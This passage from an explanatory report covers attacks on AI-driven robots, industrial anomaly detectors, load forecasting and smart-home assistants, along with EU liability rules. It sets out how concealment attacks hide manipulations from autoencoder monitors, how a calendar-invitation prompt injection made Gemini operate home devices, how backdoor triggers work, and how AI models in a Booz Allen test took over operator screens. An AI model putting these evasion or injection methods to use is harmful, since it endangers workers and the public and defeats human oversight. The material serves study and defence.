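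The model mostly accepted more ordinary tasks with the defences than without them, but this result is probably too favourable because the harmless requests were often plainly safe, such as stopping when a person gets in the way. A better test would include ordinary tasks that involve some hazard, such as cutting bread or cleaning a bath with bleach. PROTEA's false alarms about towels and lights suggest that a stricter check would interfere with ordinary work. The model also answered only "okay" or "deny" to a still picture, so these results do not show what a robot would have done.

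Yeke's team found that RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translated a request into robot commands, which removed the evidence of danger. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) traces every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in the paper's tests to an error in the formal conditions. A language model writes these conditions, so the check can be mathematically exact and still enforce the wrong rule.

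That paper's own method plans correctly around the harmful part of a request, and it refused none of 40 safe instructions. This is encouraging, but 40 instructions are too few to rule out occasional false refusals.

### A gentle pour of bleach

Limits on speed and force would stop some of these harms. If an attacker makes a robot arm swing at someone, a speed limit reduces the impact and a force limit stops the arm when it meets resistance.

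A force limit protects people less when the arm holds a knife. Suppose the limit stops the arm at 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. That force is a light push when it is spread over a flat gripper surface of 400 square millimetres. If the arm instead presses with 20 millimetres of a blade whose edge is 0.1 millimetres wide, the same force acts on 2 square millimetres, so the pressure is 200 times higher. Engineers therefore have to set the limit for the tool as well as the arm, or keep an arm that holds a knife away from people.

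Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such a zone could have protected a real hand on the Binghamton cutting board if a sensor the attacker could not spoof had located the hand. But a robot that serves food or helps someone dress must enter that zone to do its job.

A limit on movement that prevents a robot from pouring bleach would also prevent it from pouring water, because both pours have the same speed, force and path. A cup holding a quarter of a litre weighs about 3 newtons with its contents, and a careful robot may tilt it at a few centimetres a second. The emergency brake works only if someone is watching and knows what is in the cup.

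The defence must therefore use information about the liquid, and each source of that information has a weakness. A label can be wrong, and Robocurve's altered images show how easily a model accepts a false one. PROTEA's record of earlier steps would catch the bleach in the coffee cup only if the robot had identified the bleach correctly when it picked up the bottle. A tag on the bottle, read by a separate device, would not depend on the camera or the model, but the tag stays on the bottle when someone pours the bleach into a cup. Locking cleaning products away from the robot is more reliable than any of these methods.

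Ma and colleagues answer the question in their title, what breaks the security of such robots, by pointing to mismatches between the parts. Besides safe steps that add up to an unsafe whole, they name three causes:

- A plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous, because language leaves out force, friction and timing.
- The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another.
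- Small errors in perception can grow as they pass through planning and movement.

The bleach example fits this answer closely. The control software pours accurately, each step looks acceptable, and the harm depends on what the cup contains. The answer fits the printed notes and MuTRAP less well, because in those cases the model's plan was already wrong, and a better model or an honest supplier would have removed the problem.

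Ma's team also conclude that checking a plan only once, before the robot starts, is "fundamentally insufficient" because the room may change afterwards. For example, someone could swap two cups while the robot is fetching the coffee. A checker would have to check the room again just before the robot pours, when the robot can still put the cup down.

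## Do safety systems and human operators stop the harm in plants and buildings?

In most industrial plants, AI models advise people, and conventional controllers still open the valves and start the pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC say statistical models are commonly used for forecasting, optimization and helping operators make decisions. Plants also use learned models to detect faults by comparing sensor readings with the pattern of normal operation.

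An attacker who deceives such a model can still cause damage. If an intruder alters a pump's vibration readings so that a failing bearing looks healthy, staff will keep the pump running until the bearing seizes. If the model recommends settings, a false reading can also lead an operator to enter a harmful setting. A safety controller may not help in either case, because a pump can wear out, or a plant can waste chemicals for weeks, without any measurement leaving the safe range.

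### Hiding a fault from a learned detector

Stuxnet, the malware that changed the speed of uranium centrifuges, also fed false sensor readings to the plant's monitoring system. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested whether an intruder could hide a similar manipulation from a neural network. They assumed the intruder was already on the plant's network, was disturbing the physical process, and could alter some of the readings that controllers send to the monitoring computers.

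The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained on normal data to reproduce its own input. It reproduces unusual combinations of readings badly, so the size of its error can reveal an attack:

error = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n

Here d is the difference between a sensor's reading and the network's reproduction of it. The alarm sounds when the error, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold that 99.5 per cent of errors on normal data fall below.

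An invented example shows why an attacker may need to alter only a few sensors. A plant has 82 sensors, with readings scaled from 0 to 1, and an alarm that sounds when the error exceeds 0.005. The attacker drains a tank, and the level reading differs from the network's reproduction by 0.8. That sensor alone adds 0.8² ÷ 82, or 0.0078, to the error, which is enough to trigger the alarm. If the attacker alters the reading to shrink the difference to 0.2, the sensor adds only 0.0005. The alarm then stays silent as long as the other 81 sensors add less than 0.0045 in total.

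An attacker who knows the detector can repeatedly pick the sensor with the largest error and try other values from its normal range. An attacker who does not know the detector can record normal traffic and train a second autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The altered readings must also make physical sense. For example, a pump that is switched off must show a speed of zero.

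A simpler method is to replay readings from an ordinary day. This works when the attacker controls nearly all the sensors, but a partial replay can leave contradictions, such as yesterday's flow beside today's pressure. Erba's team measured how much of the time under attack the detector flagged, on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on data from a real water testbed with 82:

| Attacker's method | Simulated network | Real testbed |
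|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replays old readings on every sensor | 0% | 7% |
| Replays old readings from one controller's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| Knows the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| Does not know the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 34% | 36% |
| As above, but can read only that controller's sensors | 39% | 45% |

On the testbed data, altering 4 of the 82 sensors cut detection from 68 to 12 per cent. The team also ran five manipulations on the testbed itself, lasting from 1 to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed and none when they were, although the simulated attacker controlled every reading in this live test.

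Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent intruders from altering readings on the way from the plant, but would add costs. An intruder might also attack the computer that runs the detector. The altered readings go only to the monitoring computers, so a separate float switch wired directly to a safety controller would still stop the pump if the tank became dangerously full.

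### Attack data filed as normal

An attacker can also weaken a detector before anyone switches it on. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed after adding attack readings labeled as normal. Such mislabeling could result from tampering, or from someone misaligning the start and end times of an old attack when preparing the data.

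They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1. Adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the clean training data had very different effects:

| Detector | Attack data missed after clean training | F1, clean training | F1, 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network for sequences) | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
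| Local outlier factor | 14% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Angle-based detection | 20% | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Four simpler detectors never lost more than 0.07, even when the team added attack data equal to 10 per cent of the clean set. One of them was principal component analysis, which summarizes the readings with a few linear combinations. But the four detectors missed more attacks to begin with, between 29 and 42 per cent of the attack data.

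The three detectors that lost the most are not neural networks, so opacity does not explain the difference. They compare each new reading with its closest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack readings included as normal can make a later attack look normal. Corrupting normal readings with random noise did little harm, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level. All the results come from one testbed, and the LSTM autoencoder was tested more strictly than the others, so the exact ranking could change in other tests.

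### False temperatures and the electricity supply

Electricity companies forecast the next day's demand to decide which power stations to run. Their models use temperature forecasts, which often come from an outside weather service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who can change only those temperature forecasts, by at most 4°F, and cannot read the demand model's weights.

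If the attacker has suitable historical data, one method is to train a substitute model and attack that. If the attacker can query the real model, another is to raise and lower each temperature x by a small amount δ and compare the resulting forecasts f:

slope ≈ (f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)) ÷ 2δ

The sign of the slope shows which way to move that temperature. Chen's team tried both methods on three neural networks trained on Swiss demand data. The average forecast error rose from 1.5–1.7 per cent to 9–13 per cent.

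Overestimating demand wastes money on unnecessary generation, and underestimating it can leave too few power stations running. In a simulation of 70 days with seven generators, attacks that lowered the forecast forced the operator to cut off some customers on 19 days with the substitute method and 22 days with the query method. On at least 60 days, demand changed faster than the scheduled generators could follow.

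The simulated operator kept 3 per cent of the forecast in reserve. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 8,000 megawatts when true demand is 9,000, the reserve is 240 megawatts, but demand exceeds the forecast by 1,000. Generating capacity comes in large blocks, so the operator often has more to spare than the rule requires, which may be why most days passed without power cuts.

The 19 and 22 days are weak evidence about a real grid because the simulation left out ways a real operator could respond, such as revising the schedule during the day, starting fast generators or buying power from neighbouring countries. The attacker's substitute model also trained on the same data as the real one. The forecast errors are better evidence, and they show that an outsider may not need access to the power company's computers. Comparing two weather services would expose a large false shift, but a small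 one could look like ordinary disagreement between forecasters.

### The calendar invitation

A language model connected to household devices can do more than advise. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi and colleagues, describes prompt injections against assistants based on Google's Gemini. In the home version, the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title.
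2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, so Gemini read the title.
3. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the victim typed an ordinary word such as "thanks".
4. When the victim did so, Gemini used its connection to the home's devices.

In a staged demonstration that *WIRED* reported, an attack on an AI assistant turned off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler in a Tel Aviv apartment. The devices were real, so the test measured physical effects as well as the model's output. The attack requires the victim to ask the assistant about their calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a 2026 analysis of such attacks, examines a version that streamed video of the victim. It notes that the attack may not activate even when the victim asks, because the assistant has to retrieve the malicious calendar event.

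Nassi's team wanted to disprove the belief that attacking a deployed language model takes special access, expensive hardware or expertise in machine learning. Their attack, sent as an invitation, needed none of these, which weakens the argument that attackers will ignore the model because ordinary intrusion is easier. The team also claims that applications built on language models are more exposed to malicious text than to traditional memory flaws, but this is a judgment that does not rest on a count of attacks.

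The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google said it had seen no malicious use of the method, and it added detectors for suspicious text, filters on the assistant's output and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Nassi's team had rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They judged that the defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium, but did not measure the defences' success rate. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks are a good reason not to rely on detectors alone.

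The devices differ in how much protection they have independent of the assistant. A boiler normally has its own thermostat and pressure relief valve, which limit the harm a false command can do. Shutters have no comparable protection against someone opening them for a burglar, because opening is a normal movement.

None of the industrial incidents of 2026 described below involved a known prompt injection. The risk from prompt injection depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article, contrasts a program that summarizes maintenance records with an agent that can change plant controls. A malicious sentence in a work order could make the summarizer mislead a technician, but it could make the agent change a pump's settings without a technician.

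### Triton

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers that were the last automatic defence at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which investigators named Triton, targeted Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric.

The attack involved no AI. The intruders moved through the plant's networks to an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. The intruders then loaded their own code from the workstation.

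The controllers have redundant processors that check one another. When the code on these processors failed a comparison, some controllers went into their safe state and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt in the intrusion, which caused two emergency shutdowns according to an American indictment made public in 2022.

The plant escaped harm because the intruders triggered a consistency check, evidently by accident. A more careful attack might have left the controllers running with their protection disabled, so that a second attack could target the process. The key switch would have been a stronger defence because nobody can turn it over a network.

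Eurasia Review points out that an engineering workstation must sometimes be able to program a controller, so a firewall that correctly allows the connection does not confirm that the change is legitimate.

Hackers still reach industrial equipment. American agencies reported in April 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had tampered with controllers' project files and altered operators' displays, causing disruption and financial losses but no documented catastrophe. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that attacks over six months disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. Hackers have also attacked building systems in France, manipulating supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start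 fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, published a test in which two unnamed AI models attacked an isolated network built to resemble a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The test shows which safeguards stand between an intruder and the machinery. The company gave the models the network's address ranges but no engineering documents.

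The models met all eight goals the company had set. In one run, a model got from the network's outer defences to taking actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protective zones and limits of movement, and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands. Help Net Security notes that a skilled engineer could have done the same, so the models mainly saved time.

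One model also took over the control room's screens. It first edited the wrong version of the operator display and saw no change, then found the version in use and put its own full-screen image on it. The same model found that one gateway already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An intruder on that gateway could send commands to the equipment and alter the operators' screens at the same time.

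The model wrote that it could "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, also an opinion article, points out that the model inferred this capability. The test did not show a real operator believing false measurements. A full-screen image is also much easier to notice than a pressure reading that is wrong by 10 per cent.

Some defences did hold, at least for a time:

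- **Network defences.** Firewalls, separation between network zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions. The models often found another route.
- **A controller's refusal.** One controller at first rejected a command to stop. Help Net Security does not give the reason.
- **Local control.** In one run, a setting for local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

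The local setting worked because it prevented anyone from starting the motor over the network, so a stolen password or a better exploit would not have helped by itself. This protection is strongest when the setting is a physical switch, like the key on the Triconex controllers, because an intruder with enough access can change any setting that software can change. The drawback is that staff must walk to the motor to start it.

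To protect the laboratory, a person approved every exploit and every action that could move equipment, a rule that a real attacker would not follow. The company also chose the goals and the equipment, and nobody has independently repeated the test. The test is good evidence that models can reach machinery on a network like this one, but it does not show how many working plants an attacker could compromise as quickly.

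### Can operators catch the attack?

A person who compares the screen with the machine may catch what the automatic defences miss, but frequent false alarms make this harder. Before the live attacks on Erba's water testbed, the detector ran for seven hours without an attack and raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. At that rate, staff would face about seven a day, or 2,500 a year. Two alarms are too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate could plausibly be from one to 25 a day. Even at one a day, a plant attacked once a year would have hundreds of false alarms for each real one.

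Raising the alarm threshold reduces the interruptions but gives an attacker more room to hide.

People also watch less carefully for problems when a machine usually finds them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students in a simulated flight task an automatic aid that was highly reliable but occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

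Professionals also follow wrong advice from automated systems, though experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, the least experienced group classified 80 per cent of scans correctly and the most experienced 82 per cent. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent in the least experienced group and 46 per cent in the most experienced.

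Neither study took place in a plant, where a crew may have more time and can consult colleagues. But both tested ordinary errors, whereas an attacker can choose a moment when the crew is busy. Relying on advice that is nearly always right is usually sensible, so telling staff to be more sceptical will probably change little.

Staff may also lose the skills they need to take over when they switch the model off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Even so, plants that plan to fall back on manual control, as the December 2025 guidance advises,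 have a reason to practise it regularly.

An alarm or recommendation without a usable reason is especially hard to question. If an operator receives a recommendation to lower the pressure in a pipe with only a confidence score, they have little to help them decide whether to obey, refuse or spend time investigating. An autoencoder can at least show which sensors produced the largest errors, but an attacker in Erba's experiments would have altered those readings first.

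Adding explanations does not reliably solve this. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. CW-Net's explanations of a car's decisions did help people, but those explanations also depend on accurate sensor readings.

A measurement that does not pass through the model or its network, such as a mechanical gauge on the pipe, is more useful. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and often followed the aid anyway, so a plant also needs a rule requiring someone to read the gauge before making a risky change. Eurasia Review suggests that before accepting new equipment, plants test how quickly operators recognize a misleading display. Staff could show a false pressure reading on a training screen and the true one on a gauge across the room.

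## Which duties fall on developers and which on operators?

A company that trains a robot's model knows the training data and can test the weights, but it may never visit the warehouse where the robot works. The warehouse's staff know its aisles and shortcuts but usually cannot inspect the model. The robot maker often buys its model from another company, in which case there are two developers.

| | Model maker | Robot maker | Operator |
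|---|---|---|---|
| **Can know** | Training data, weights and test results, but not the site | How the robot moves and brakes, but little about the supplier's data | The site, its people and who has access, but not how the model works |
| **Can change** | The model and how it is released | Control software, speed limits, safety controller, updates | Where the robot works, barriers, passwords, staff rules |
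| **Stands to lose** | Customers and compensation payments | Compensation, recalls, injured test staff | Injured workers, broken equipment, lost working time |

If a particular parcel label makes a robot swing its arm, the warehouse operator can remove the label at once but cannot tell which other labels would do the same. The model's developer could search for them but may not know what labels the warehouse uses. The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants recommends that vendors tell operators more about the AI in their products, but it is voluntary.

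### Reporting a weakness in a model

Someone who finds an ordinary software bug usually tells the maker privately and waits for a repair. The bug then gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of known flaws. An operator can look up the number, check which versions have the bug and install a repaired version.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report from a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022, explains why AI weaknesses fit this routine badly. Repairing a model may mean retraining it at great expense, and the new version may do worse on ordinary inputs. Sometimes no repair is possible, so a developer may keep a model in use despite a known weakness. If a company retrains its model constantly, a weakness may change before anyone investigates it. People may also disagree about what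 counts as a weakness. For example, sunglasses can defeat face recognition, but wearing them is not normally an attack.

A weakness in one base model can also affect hundreds of models derived from it. Suppose that 30 robot makers each adapt the same base model for four tasks and compress every version for two kinds of onboard computer, producing 240 files. Repairing the base model fixes none of these files until the robot makers repeat their own training, compression and tests. Some of the 240 may not have the weakness, because attacks don't always work on every version of a model, but somebody has to test them to find out.

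Workshop participants thought existing procedures could cover most AI weaknesses with some changes. They were more worried that companies rarely told each other about attacks and had no trusted place to do so. The largest change since the workshop came in September 2026, when EU law began requiring manufacturers to report some weaknesses to the authorities.

Whether a model should have its own CVE entry is still disputed. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, argues that this is usually "the wrong scope" because the real flaws are in the software that loads and uses the weights. That is true of pickle files that run an attacker's program when a developer opens them, but not of a backdoor in the weights, where operators need to know which model file to remove, just as they would with a malicious software package. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for adversarial examples than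 for backdoors, since so many vision models have them that separate entries would give operators little useful information.

The CVE system is also short of capacity. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that software developers were struggling to keep up with a flood of vulnerability reports, some of them completely wrong. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to help with flaws that AI companies find using their models, not with weaknesses in the models.

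### What European law requires

Most of the European duties fall on the companies that make products:

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use |
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly machine manufacturers | Make the machine safe, including against tampering | 20 January 2027 |
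| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Mainly machine manufacturers | Match the AI Act's level of protection | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Mainly manufacturers of connected products | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | Mainly manufacturers of connected products | Design securely, check components, repair flaws | 11 December 2027 |
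| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Compensate people harmed by defective products | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act's demand for resilience to attack is more flexible than critics suggest when they call it impossibly high. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a provider's security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must deal with poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples "where appropriate". A provider may also use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, so an independent limit can help to meet the requirement.

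The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed these duties because technical standards were late. They now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, including AI safety components in water and electricity supply, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 15 does not apply directly to factory robots or cars. Cars were already on a list of products subject to only a few of the AI Act's articles, and the omnibus moved machinery to that list. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on robustness, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

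The omnibus does not tell the Commission to copy two other rules from the AI Act, Articles 25 and 26. Article 26 sets duties for operators. Article 25 requires a company that supplies an AI component to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the developer of the finished system. The omnibus added fines for breaking Article 25, but the article won't cover machinery. A robot maker may therefore have to show that its model is robust without a right under Article 25 to learn how its supplier trained it. If the model is general-purpose, its maker must usually give the robot maker some documentation under a separate article.

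The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions explains that a correction moved its application date from 14 to 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not take the machine outside its defined task and movement space, which comes close to requiring an independent limit.

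The extra AI requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. A machine's AI is normally high-risk only if the machine needs an outside safety assessment, for example because a self-evolving model performs a safety function. A robot maker that relies on a light curtain for safety may therefore avoid the extra requirements. This is a good incentive to use limits that are independent of the model, but it could mean the model itself is examined less closely.

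The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products that connect to a device or network. If a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the fuller details. The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

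SAFECode, a software industry group, points out that the reporting duty covers products already on sale. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), the reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem, and a customer's complaint can be enough to start it.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act places the duty to report on manufacturers and, to a more limited extent, on organisations that support the development of open-source software for commercial use. Operators may report voluntarily without increasing their liability. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is therefore too broad when it says that "all entities must now report". The Act excludes cars covered by EU vehicle-safety rules. Its duties could change, because negotiators are still discussing a separate package on data and cybersecurity. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, expects agreement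 in the first half of 2027.

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of software, including AI, count as manufacturers. The rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

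Opacity can work in the injured person's favour. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively hard to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise, which may be difficult if its own engineers cannot explain the model.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published drafts.

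### The UN rules for vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles, and the EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. After sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

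The regulation places no duties on drivers or fleet operators. The threats it lists mostly concern servers, communications, software updates and stored data, so it covers the theft of an update key better than a sticker put on a stop sign to fool a vehicle's vision system.

### Law and voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States had no comprehensive AI law when Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023, and Congress has not passed one since. Several older laws still bind developers and operators:

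- Employers must keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. An employer could argue that an attack nobody has seen outside a laboratory is not yet a recognized hazard.
- Vehicle manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects. In 2021 the federal road safety agency also ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes.
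- Companies must not deceive customers. Musser and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that exaggerates how robust its model is, though they knew of no such case.
- State law lets injured people sue over negligence and defective products. Courts have rarely ruled on whether a security failure makes a company liable, so developers have little precedent to go by.

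An injured worker can usually claim compensation from the employer without proving fault but cannot also sue the employer for negligence. The worker can still sue the company that made the robot and perhaps the company that made the model.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework and its catalogue of attacks are voluntary, as is the federal road safety agency's cybersecurity advice to carmakers. A court may still treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

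### A planted trigger in a warehouse

In this invented case, a warehouse in the EU buys a new robot arm in late 2028, when all the rules above apply. The arm sorts parcels using another company's vision-language-action model, which the robot maker has fine-tuned on pictures from a contractor. A laser scanner, independent of the model, stops the arm when a person comes within 1.2 metres. The arm often stops for people who are only passing, so a supervisor reduces the distance to 0.6 metres.

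Somebody has planted a backdoor in the model that is triggered by a small printed symbol, and a parcel arrives with that symbol on it. The arm swings out at 1 metre a second towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. It reacts and brakes as quickly as the arm in the earlier calculation, so it must begin stopping when she is 0.89 metres away to avoid hitting her. With the supervisor's setting, it is still moving at about half a metre a second when it hits her and breaks her wrist, whereas with the original setting it would have stopped in time.

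Under the Product Liability Directive, the worker can seek full compensation from the robot maker, and from the model maker if the model was defective when the model maker sold it. Neither maker can reduce its liability to her by blaming the person who planted the trigger.

The model maker would have to show that the model it sold had no backdoor. Investigators who know the trigger can test the original file and the fine-tuned version. If only the fine-tuned version reacts to the symbol, the backdoor probably came from the contractor's pictures or from tampering at the robot maker. A signed hash would prove which file the model maker supplied, and a provenance record would help trace the model's training data.

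If the original file reacts too, the model maker could argue that nobody could have found the backdoor. The directive allows this defence, although member states may exclude it. The defence depends on whether scientific and technical knowledge made the backdoor discoverable, regardless of how hard the company looked. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of undetectable backdoors would support the defence only if the backdoor were of the kind they studied. If an available scanner finds it, the defence fails. A model maker that gave its model away outside any commercial activity would not be liable under the directive, which would leave the robot maker to pay.

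**The robot maker** is liable for the whole robot, including a model it bought, though it can try to recover the money from its supplier. To show that it met its other duties, it would need:

1. A risk assessment that considered tampering with the model.
2. Records of its checks on the supplier's model and the contractor's pictures.
3. Proof that the laser scanner could stop the arm without the model's cooperation.
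4. Instructions that gave a minimum stopping distance and explained why it mattered.

The last item could decide much of the dispute. If the control panel let a supervisor choose 0.6 metres without a password or a warning, the worker could argue that this was a defect too. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a supervisor might shorten a stopping distance that slows down work.

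The robot maker must also report the attack. Suppose the injury happens on Monday, and investigators give the company good evidence of the planted trigger at 3 p.m. on Thursday. The early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Friday and the details by the same time on Sunday. Retraining the model might take ten weeks, but a workaround, such as covering the symbol before parcels reach the robot, could be ready within days. The final report is due 14 days after that workaround is available, perhaps long before anyone has repaired the model.

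The warehouse would have to show why it changed the setting, who approved the change and whether anyone reassessed the risk. EU employers must give workers equipment that they can use safely, and the planted trigger does not explain why the scanner acted too late. The employer's liability depends on national law, and in many countries an insurance scheme compensates injured workers. If the change created a new hazard that required new protective devices, the warehouse might also take on a manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation.

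The warehouse cannot recover its own losses under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. If the robot stands idle for ten weeks, the warehouse has to rely on its purchase contract to recover the loss. It should also keep the camera images, scanner logs and parcel label, because without them the other two companies could blame an ordinary malfunction or each other.

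### Who should bear the burden?

People who would put the burden on developers point out that only developers can examine the training data and weights, and that one repair can protect every customer. Operators can't judge a closed model before they buy it. A developer that has to pay for injuries also has a reason to run tests that customers would never see.

A developer may test a model carefully and still miss a weakness, and it cannot know every site where the model is used. If it has to pay for whatever goes wrong, it may forbid customers to use the model near people. Operators who ignore the ban would have less protection than they had before it.

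The argument for making operators responsible is that they choose where to use the system and maintain its safeguards. In the hypothetical warehouse, the supervisor, not either developer, shortened the stopping distance. An operator can also fence off a robot without knowing anything about its model. This argument is weaker when the operator is a small business that relied on the maker's instructions, or when the maker has locked the settings.

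Whether it is cheaper to retrain the model or add scanners depends on how many robots use the model, so comparing costs does not settle the dispute. If retraining costs €2 million and an extra scanner costs €4,000 per robot, the two options cost the same at 500 robots. With 100 robots, retraining costs €20,000 per robot, so scanners are cheaper. With 10,000 robots, retraining is cheaper, at €200 per robot. However, retraining may remove only the trigger that investigators found, while a scanner can also stop the arm when an attacker uses a different trigger.

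A sensible division would give each duty to the company that can carry it out. The model maker would document its data and disclose known weaknesses, the robot maker would build a limit that works without the model, and the operator would keep that limit in place. European law comes fairly close to this division for robot makers and operators. It is weaker on what model makers must tell robot makers, because Article 25 does not cover machinery. A large robot maker can demand the information in its contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever its supplier offers.
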